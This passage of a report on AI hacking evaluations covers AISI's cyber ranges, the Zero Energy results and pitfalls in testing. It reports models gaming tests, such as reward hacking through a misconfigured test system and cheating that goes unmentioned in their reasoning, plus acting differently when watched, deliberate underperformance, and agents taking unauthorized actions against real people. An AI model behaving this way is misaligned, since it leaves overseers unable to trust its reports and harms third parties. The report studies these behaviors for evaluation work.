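The second range, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. In both ranges, AISI starts the agent with access to the network already gained.

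Models before Claude Mythos Preview made only partial progress on The Last Ones. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps over 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, as AISI reported in April 2026. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts. Its seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 18 steps

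That is only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's higher average came mostly from the three attempts that completed the range. This suggests that the range has a few hard points in the middle, and an agent that gets past them has a good chance of finishing.

Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI cautions against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

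AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It was the first model to complete both ranges. The table shows how many attempts each model finished.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
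| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not solved |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. If two models were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance of a difference as large as 3 of 10 versus 6 of 10. The evidence that the newer checkpoint was better therefore comes partly from Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

AISI points out that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. The two checkpoints are in some ways a better comparison than two separate models, since they probably share most of their pre-training. But Anthropic has not said what changed between them, so it is unclear whether more reasoning training, more practice with tools or something else caused the improvement.

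GPT-5.5's success matters mainly because it came from a different company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, later achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

### A network with no planted route

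High scores on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are hard to interpret because AISI deliberately put a route through each network, whereas real companies try to remove such routes. An agent that knows the common weaknesses can therefore check for them one by one.

AISI's third range, Zero Energy, is closer to that situation. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps and didn't deliberately leave attackers a way through. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on cyber defense, helped review the design.

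Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the company's Windows computers as belonging to three separately administered groups, for corporate work, network management, and research. The defenses include a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for attacks.

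The agent starts on a machine with standard security tools and a connection to the network, but it has no login details for the company's systems. AISI told the agents only their goal, which is to gain control of the Windows computers in the research group. An agent proves it has done this by recovering the stored form of the main administrator's password.

The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

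### The Zero Energy results

AISI published its first results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It had tested three OpenAI models, and two of them solved the range in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

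An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much, though many headlines used the figures from the fastest run.

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing the same:

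0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

Even 78% would be a large improvement on the results from spring, when the best model finished 6 of 10 attempts at an easier range. No completed run failed, so the cost per success was about the same as the cost per attempt.

GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs succeeded with fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones. Many earlier models had failed on that easier range with the larger budget, so a bigger token budget alone can't explain the success. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

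GPT-6.2 Astra spent five hours breaking into the range. A useful comparison would be the time skilled human attackers need, which AISI estimates at 20 hours for The Last Ones, though it says it can't put a precise figure on how much harder Zero Energy is. Some news coverage instead compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but as Thesis9 points out, building a network and attacking it are different jobs.

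### How the Astra models worked

AISI describes the two Astra models' work as original and experimental security research. When a service had no obvious weakness, the models formed a hypothesis about how it might fail and designed an experiment to test it. They combined what they learned from different machines. When the available tools were broken or unsuitable, they repaired them or wrote new ones. The work drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

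In earlier tests, o1-preview sometimes stuck with a failing strategy, while o3 sometimes gave up on a strategy after a small setback. An agent that tests its hypotheses is less likely to make either mistake, because a well-designed experiment shows whether the idea or the command was wrong.

The Astra models also stayed on track through a much longer attack without a plan from the testers, whereas o3 had failed OpenAI's small 2025 ranges even when given a plan. Earlier models had often handled single steps well but, as Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes, failed to put them in order or to fix errors they had caused.

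A simpler explanation for part of the change in behavior is that experimental research was mostly unnecessary on The Last Ones, because AISI had planted weaknesses that an agent could recognize. Models such as Mythos Preview may have been able to do some of this research but never needed to. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are better evidence that the Astra models had improved, because it faced the same problem they did.

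### Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with the Astra models

Going from no successes to success in every run looks like an enormous improvement, but a pass-or-fail test can turn a moderate improvement into a result like this. Suppose, for illustration, that taking over a network depends on five separate discoveries, and the agent has to make all of them. An agent that makes each discovery half the time will finish

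0.5^5 ≈ 3% of its runs

and will probably fail all of 12 attempts. An agent that makes each discovery 99% of the time will finish

0.99^5 ≈ 95% of its runs

and is slightly more likely than not to succeed in all 12. The second agent is about twice as likely to make any one discovery, but one scores zero and the other scores 100%.

Tests with a wider range of difficulty suggest that the real improvement was large but not that extreme. In September 2026, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tests. The first four rows of the table come from FrontierCyber, in which models attack real products without planted flaws. The last row comes from CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks.

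| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded roughly twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on most of these tests, and more than four times as often on the easy FrontierCyber challenges. It succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy but failed about two in five attempts on CyScenarioBench. The tests differ in too many ways to say which is harder, but a perfect score on one network doesn't mean that a model will succeed at every long attack.

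On FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The method of rating difficulty may explain this odd pattern. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that when nobody has planted a flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard a target will be. Irregular therefore estimates difficulty from features such as the programming language, the strength of the defenses and how thoroughly other people have already searched the product for flaws, then checks the estimates against how models perform. Improvement within each difficulty level is more informative than comparisons between levels.

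#### What caused the improvement

None of this shows how much reasoning training contributed, because OpenAI trained both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to reason. The later model could also be better because of its pre-training or additional training on long tasks.

The behavior AISI saw doesn't separate the effects of these causes either. Forming hypotheses and revising plans look like products of reasoning training, but a good hypothesis about an unfamiliar service also takes detailed technical knowledge, and building a working tool is mostly programming.

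The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees improvements in hacking as increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as autonomy and programming, rather than the result of training models to hack. If so, better reasoning is one of several contributors, and developers may unintentionally produce models that are better at hacking.

Even comparing the same base model with and without reasoning training might not give a clear answer on Zero Energy, because both versions could easily score 0%, or both 100%. The Last Ones would be more useful, since it also counts the steps a model completes.

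### Differences from a real network

AISI intended the models to start outside the company's internal network, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though the models had no login details. The runs therefore provide little evidence about breaking in from outside, but they do show that the models could take over the network once they could reach its internal systems. AISI's earlier ranges also started after the first break-in.

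Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to limit help with hacking, so the results show what the underlying model can do. That is the relevant measure if safeguards might fail or somebody might steal the model, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user could get the public version to do.

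Several of the network's defenses were missing or weaker than they could have been. AISI turned off a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in protected memory, because it worked badly on simulated computers. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A company with current software and every protection running would have been a harder target, but it's unclear how much harder.

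The size of the network could have helped or hindered the models. Zero Energy has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. These would have given the agents more to explore, but also more possible weaknesses to exploit and users to deceive. AISI notes that few organizations now run everything on their own premises, as Zero Energy does.

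AISI disconnected the models from the internet, so they could not look up published attacks during a run. It also thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. AISI therefore describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

#### Active defenders

The most important difference from a real attack is probably that no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder, though Zero Energy's security software could block some attacks automatically. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team plenty of time to respond. In a real attack, it might also have to work more slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

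*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents attacking simulated networks, first with no defender and then with another AI agent defending. Without a defender, the attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100%. In a military scenario with about 15 machines, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 fully contained the attack in 48 minutes. In a company network, it did not fully stop the attackers, but it tripled the time they needed and reduced the number of machines they compromised by 45%.

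These results can't be applied directly to the Astra models, which came later and may be much harder to stop. But they show that success on an undefended range can greatly overstate success against an active defender, by an amount that depends on the network. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests probably need active defenders now that simpler tests are too easy for the models. Tests with defenders are more expensive, though, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

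According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one inside. This should help measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to move around afterwards.

### Results from Anthropic and Google

AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for any other company's models, although it expects to test some. It is therefore unknown whether Anthropic's or Google's best models would fail. Scores on The Last Ones do not reliably predict scores on Zero Energy, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones and then failed Zero Energy every time.

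Anthropic has worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on a simulated water treatment plant. Anthropic says that researchers there used Claude to recreate attacks on the plant, and that the laboratory estimated this took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had built some of the agent's tools in advance and told it which attacks to emulate. The result suggests that a model can save experts a lot of time, but it isn't comparable with results from tests where an agent receives only a goal and has to find its own way through a network.

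Google is harder to place. AISI's April chart of results on The Last Ones covers nine models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Months before AISI published its results, OpenAI had begun to prepare for the top level of its cybersecurity scale. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model as Critical if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws, known as zero-days, in many well-protected and important real systems, and write working exploits for them without human help
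- plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's early results were so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level. It then released Astra as its first Critical model. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and independently discovered exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in the GPT-6.2 system card.

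AISI says its results support the rating, specifically the part about planning and carrying out new attacks. The evidence fits most of that definition well, because the models received only a goal, found a route AISI had not planned, and followed it to the end. The target may not count as well protected, since some defenses were off and nobody was responding to the attack. Still, Zero Energy followed many standard security practices, and the definition doesn't include evading a security team.

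The evidence on zero-days is more mixed. OpenAI's discoveries in browsers and operating systems are impressive because developers protect these products heavily, but GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, so some real targets were still too hard for it. OpenAI needs evidence for only one of the two abilities to justify the rating.

Despite the Critical rating, not every user has access to these abilities. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, so even the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse could be a problem without other protections. OpenAI also monitors conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers high-risk. Its Daybreak program offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses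 less.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's assessment

The NCSC called the Zero Energy result a significant step up in hacking ability. But its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

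Haigh nevertheless thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. This is a reasonable inference, because the NCSC often sees poor security in real organizations, and Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of them. A company with outdated software and nobody watching its alerts lacks the defenses that would normally make a real network harder to attack than AISI's simulation.

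The NCSC advised organizations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix security flaws within hours instead of days. Most of its other advice was familiar, such as taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, protecting administrator accounts and keeping working backups, but Haigh said it had become more urgent.

Haigh also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027. This would matter because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't monitor its use. The forecast relies on AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones.

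That estimate may be too short for attacks on whole networks. AISI found a wider gap on The Last Ones than on its separate hacking challenges. The best open-weight model there, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its earlier comparison whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden improvement that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so even if open-weight models took a year to match it, they would still arrive within Haigh's forecast.

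## How far the tests can be trusted

Safety ratings and forecasts like these rely on test scores, which can be wrong in either direction. A score can be too high because the agent reached the flag by a route the test's designers didn't intend or found the answer online, or too low because its scaffold suited it badly or it refused to try. Errors that affect old and new models equally do little harm to comparisons between them, but some errors have grown as models improved, and those also distort the apparent rate of progress.

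### Unintended solutions

In September 2024, one of OpenAI's tests of o1-preview became impossible because the machine that the model had to attack failed to start. The model was a version without o1-preview's extra safety training. While looking for the missing machine, it found a misconfigured part of OpenAI's test system and used that to get the flag. OpenAI considers the behavior harmless and says the test system stayed secure because its protection did not depend on the misconfigured part. But a program that checks only the flag would count this result as a real solution.

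OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means meeting a test's scoring rule in a way its designers did not intend. The shortcuts behind most of o1-preview's solutions are a milder problem. In one challenge, the organizers expected players to need an advanced programming technique, but a simple one worked. The solution was legitimate, since a human contestant would have earned the points the same way, but the organizers had rated the challenge as harder than it was.

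OpenAI reported that reasoning skills contributed to more reward hacking than it had seen from GPT-4o. This is plausible, since a model that is good at changing plans will be good at finding a way around a broken challenge. Three months later, though, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reported no such behavior from the full o1 on its hacking tasks. The full o1 may have met fewer broken challenges, so this result doesn't refute the earlier view.

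Later evidence comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AISI. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a search of CAISI's old test records for cheating. They count an agent as cheating if it exploits a difference between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. The percentages below are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases.

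| Test | How agents cheated | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or solutions online | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Overloaded the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |

On CVE-Bench, CAISI caught GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 using an easy loophole. GPT-4o is a chat model, so a model can find such a loophole without reasoning training. CAISI caught only o3 and GPT-5 solving Cybench challenges by finding answers online, and GPT-5 did so more often. Both are reasoning models, but so are several models that CAISI did not catch doing this, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Skill with tools may matter more than reasoning for finding answers online.

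Even rare cheating can matter when testers report pass@k. If an agent had a 4.8% chance of cheating successfully on every attempt at every task, its pass@12 from cheating alone would be

1 − (1 − 0.048)^12 ≈ 0.45

Most of the cheating on CVE-Bench occurred in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models found the same loophole. If three tasks had loopholes, cheating could add at most 20 percentage points to an agent's score, however many attempts it made.

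Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. Every model in CAISI's records tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench challenge, and none guessed right. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five newer models, all of which sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

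AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of each model's training have a large effect. All five models can reason at length, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning training makes cheating more common.

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible, much like o1-preview's broken challenge. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test system, which set off a security alert. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a similar case from 2025, in which an agent that had run out of approaches found the flag in a database that belonged to the test system. All these cases began with a mistake by the testers, so building the tests more carefully would prevent many of them.

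Giving agents internet access makes such behavior more dangerous. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to learn what the models could do.

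#### Finding and counting the cheating

Cheating usually makes a score too high, and the main remedy is to read what the agents did. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the center reviewed more records than its staff could read. Several language models review each run, using a list of known ways to cheat and a description of the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then check the successful ones. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, says the reviewers became more reliable once they were given the intended solution.

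Asking a model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the action that AISI classified as cheating.

AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results. Testers must also decide how to score the cheating they find. In its tests of o3, METR scored successful reward hacks as zero, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*. Heavy cheating can still make a test unreliable, and AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

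### Contamination

Many CTF players publish their solutions after a contest, so a model with a web browser may be able to look up an answer instead of solving the challenge. The clearest measurement is in OpenAI's *deep research system card*, which covers the company's 2025 web-research agent. With 12 attempts per challenge, the agent solved 55% of the collegiate challenges without browsing and 91% with it.

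OpenAI then removed the attempts in which the agent had found hints or solutions online. The table gives pass@1 for the agent with browsing.

| Level | All attempts | Contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High-school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After this correction, the scores with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error. Browsing had apparently raised the uncorrected scores by giving the agent the answers, and had done little to improve its hacking.

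The size of the correction depends on how one treats the contaminated attempts. Suppose a share c of the collegiate attempts was contaminated and all of those succeeded. Removing them lowers the score from 56.8% to 39%, so

(0.568 − c) / (1 − c) = 0.39

which gives c ≈ 0.29. Counting these attempts as failures would lower the score further, to about 28%. Removing them assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest, while counting them as failures assumes that it would have solved none. Agents probably look for answers more often when they are stuck, so one might expect the truth to lie in between. In this case the match with the scores without browsing suggests that removal was about right.

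Some cases are also hard to classify. An agent may come across part of a solution without looking for it, or look for one and find only the solution to a different challenge, which OpenAI doesn't count as contamination.

#### Remembered answers

Cutting off the internet doesn't help if the model read the answers during training. *Beyond Success Rate* tested for this on BOTS v1, a public set of questions from 2017 about two simulated security incidents. An agent normally has to search the logs to answer them. The researchers also gave models the questions without the logs or any tools.

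| Model | As an agent with tools | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |

Three models got at least half the points from the questions alone, without seeing any evidence. Some answers may be easy to guess, but that should have helped all six models, so the large differences between them suggest that some had memorized the answers. Subtracting a model's question-only score from its score as an agent could remove too much, because the model might also have been able to find the memorized answers in the logs. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Fable 5 are the easiest to trust, since little of either model's score could have come from memory.

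Public hacking tests have the same weakness as BOTS v1, which tests defense. A model trained in 2026, for example, is more likely to have had the solutions to Cybench's challenges in its training data than one trained in early 2024. This contamination tends to make newer models look better by comparison and progress look faster.

Solutions can also leak from the test itself. CAISI once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read, and the agents found it. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) reports that strong results on a security benchmark run by the software company Endor Labs came partly from leaked files and partly from models' memory of the official fixes.

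Private challenges and challenges written for a live contest avoid most of these problems. For public ones, testers can block websites that contain answers or disconnect the agent from the internet. OpenAI downloaded the necessary software in advance and checked that every challenge was still solvable offline. But real attackers can use search engines, so an offline score may understate what a model could do with one.

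### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. In 2024, o1-preview solved 10% of Cybench in the benchmark's original scaffold. *Beyond Success Rate* reports 94.1% for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The researchers used 39 of the challenges, with three attempts at each and a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and counted refusals as failures.

| Model | Score | Refused attempts | Cost per solved challenge |
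|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 of 117 | – |

GPT-5.5 failed seven attempts on Cybench, and the researchers classified seven of its attempts as refusals, so every failure seems to have been a refusal. The results give no evidence that GPT-5.5 was unable to solve any of the challenges. A better model could hardly score higher, so Cybench would not measure any further progress.

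The models still differ in cost. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt and GPT-5.5 only 21, but DeepSeek's tokens are so cheap that each solved challenge cost nearly the same with either model. The researchers also calculated how each model would have scored if its attempts had ended at $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8's score would have fallen by 18.8 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, because GPT-5.5 solved most challenges cheaply.

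These dollar figures cover the model and any paid tools, but not computers or staff time. On BOTS v1, Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 tool calls over the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0% with 4,450. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't cover the best models of late 2026.

Solving easy puzzles efficiently is weak evidence that a model can carry out harder attacks, so testers also need harder tasks. Harder tasks bring back the problem of small samples, because a realistic network takes months to build and a tester may have only two or three. A saturated test is still useful for ruling models out, since a model that fails easy challenges for lack of skill is unlikely to complete a whole attack.

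### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Before OpenAI released o1, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, gave the model tasks in which its assigned goal conflicted with its developers' goals. In 37% of scenarios, o1 followed the developers' goals when it believed it was being tested and switched to its assigned goal when it believed it was in use with little oversight. Apollo designed these scenarios to bring out such behavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

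Apollo's method for o1-preview is a good way to detect whether a model acts differently when it believes it is being tested. Apollo wrote two versions of a scenario that differed only in whether the model would find evidence that it had already been deployed. If the model's behavior differs between the two versions, its belief about being tested is the likely reason.

The direction of the error depends on what the test measures. Apollo also found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests when this served their goals, which would make an ability score too low. In a test of safeguards, a model might refuse more often than it would in real use and look safer than it is. None of these experiments measured hacking skill. The rapid rise in hacking scores makes widespread underperformance unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller effect, especially in models that are better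 at recognizing tests.

A model can hardly avoid knowing that a CTF is a test, because the instructions ask for a flag. This may make it more willing to attack than it would be if the target seemed real, so a CTF score is better evidence of a model's ability than of how it would behave outside a test. Reading the chain of thought might not show whether a model recognized the test, since AISI found that models often cheated without writing about it.

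### Realism

CTF scores overestimate success in a real attack because a CTF has a guaranteed solution and no defenders. As OpenAI's deep research card points out, the player also gets one well-defined task and a hint about how to approach it, while a real attacker has to decide which of many weaknesses matter.

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 vulnerable web services running side by side, instead of on a single known target. The agents were not told what the services were or where their flaws lay. One agent mapped the services, and small teams of agents then explored each one under fixed limits on cost and steps.

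| Model | Flags submitted | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro did best, but the difference between 11 and 8 correct flags out of 40 could easily be chance. The scaffold did much of the target selection by sending a team to every service it found, so low scores don't prove that models are bad at choosing targets. Rani and colleagues' main comparison also included no runs on the same 40 challenges one at a time, so it is unclear how much having many targets hurt the agents' performance.

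Wiz Research and Irregular made that comparison on a smaller scale. They built 10 web challenges modeled on flaws in real companies and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models solved the same nine. Six cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10. The testers then pointed the agents at the domain that hosted all the challenges. The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from one part of the site to another and often didn't follow up promising leads.

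The researchers also tried an agent on a real security incident, giving it three web directories as a starting point. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how the attacker had got in. A human investigator searched more widely and found the weakness in about five minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and knew where not to look. This is only one case, but it shows that a starting hint can mislead an agent that relies on it too heavily.

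These results are for models from 2025. The Astra models have since found their own way through Zero Energy, although a router error meant they didn't have to get past its outer defenses. The best agents are therefore probably much better at exploring now.

#### Partial credit

When a task is too hard for any model to finish, a pass-or-fail score can't show how the models differ. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) split 10 challenges into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting into the machine. Each challenge ran on a complete virtual computer, and the agent attacked it from another. The researchers tested each of the 10 models three times on every challenge. In early trials, no agent gained full control of any machine, so a pass-or-fail test would have given every model zero.

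GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, MiniMax-M1 reached 22%, and the weakest model, Nemotron-3 Nano, reached 5%. The agents did best on familiar kinds of web attack and worst when they had to find something unusual. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then tended to repeat failed commands or start over.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored this low even though it passed 9 of 10 of the older scenarios on OpenAI's cyber ranges, where one success in 16 long attempts counted as a pass. Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead averaged three runs, stopped each at 60 steps and used the same general-purpose scaffold for every model. They also excluded expensive models. They concluded that current agents remain limited, but this was already out of date for the best models when they presented it in July 2026, because Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack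 in April.

Partial credit brings its own source of error, because somebody has to judge whether the agent reached each checkpoint. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarize each run and another judge the summary. They compared the results with human judgments using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

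Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. If they agree on 86% of checkpoints and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. The best pair of models reached about 0.72, close to the average of 0.78 between pairs of humans. But when one model wrote the summaries, kappa was below zero (worse than chance) for all four judges, which suggests that a bad summary can leave out evidence the judge needs.

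### Small samples and unequal effort

Published error margins may be too narrow. OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals for pass@1 by repeatedly drawing random samples from a model's attempts at each problem. The o3 card warns that this captures luck in the attempts but not in the choice of problems. For example, suppose a model always passes 12 of 15 scenarios and always fails the other three. Every resample gives exactly 80%, so the calculation shows no uncertainty at all. But if the scenarios are a random sample of possible attacks, the standard error is

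√(0.8 × 0.2 / 15) ≈ 0.10

or 10 percentage points.

Comparing results task by task is better, because any luck in which tasks were selected then affects both sides. *Beyond Success Rate* compared its spending limits this way. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points from spending more than $0.80 per attempt, with a 95% interval of 10.3 to 29.1, which is wide but excludes zero.

Even with more challenges and attempts, a comparison can mislead if testers try harder with one model than with another. When OpenAI tested deep research without browsing, it adjusted the settings and tools by hand to improve the score of the version without safety training, but didn't do this for the other models in the comparison. It also took the scores for GPT-4o and o1 from earlier reports that used slightly older challenges, and noted that those scores might be too low. Both choices would make deep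 research's lead look larger.

Safeguards can distort a comparison even more, so a low score means little without a report of how often the model refused. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench, below o1-preview's 10% in 2024, but Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and solved the other 11. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. Verification may not explain the whole change, since the later runs were on a different date and GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

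Running every model in the same scaffold makes the comparison simple but can penalize a model trained with different tools, as METR found with o1. Giving each model its best scaffold comes closer to measuring the most it can do, but the result then depends on how much time the testers spent on each. Reporting both scores would show how much the choice of scaffold matters.

### Reading a reported gain

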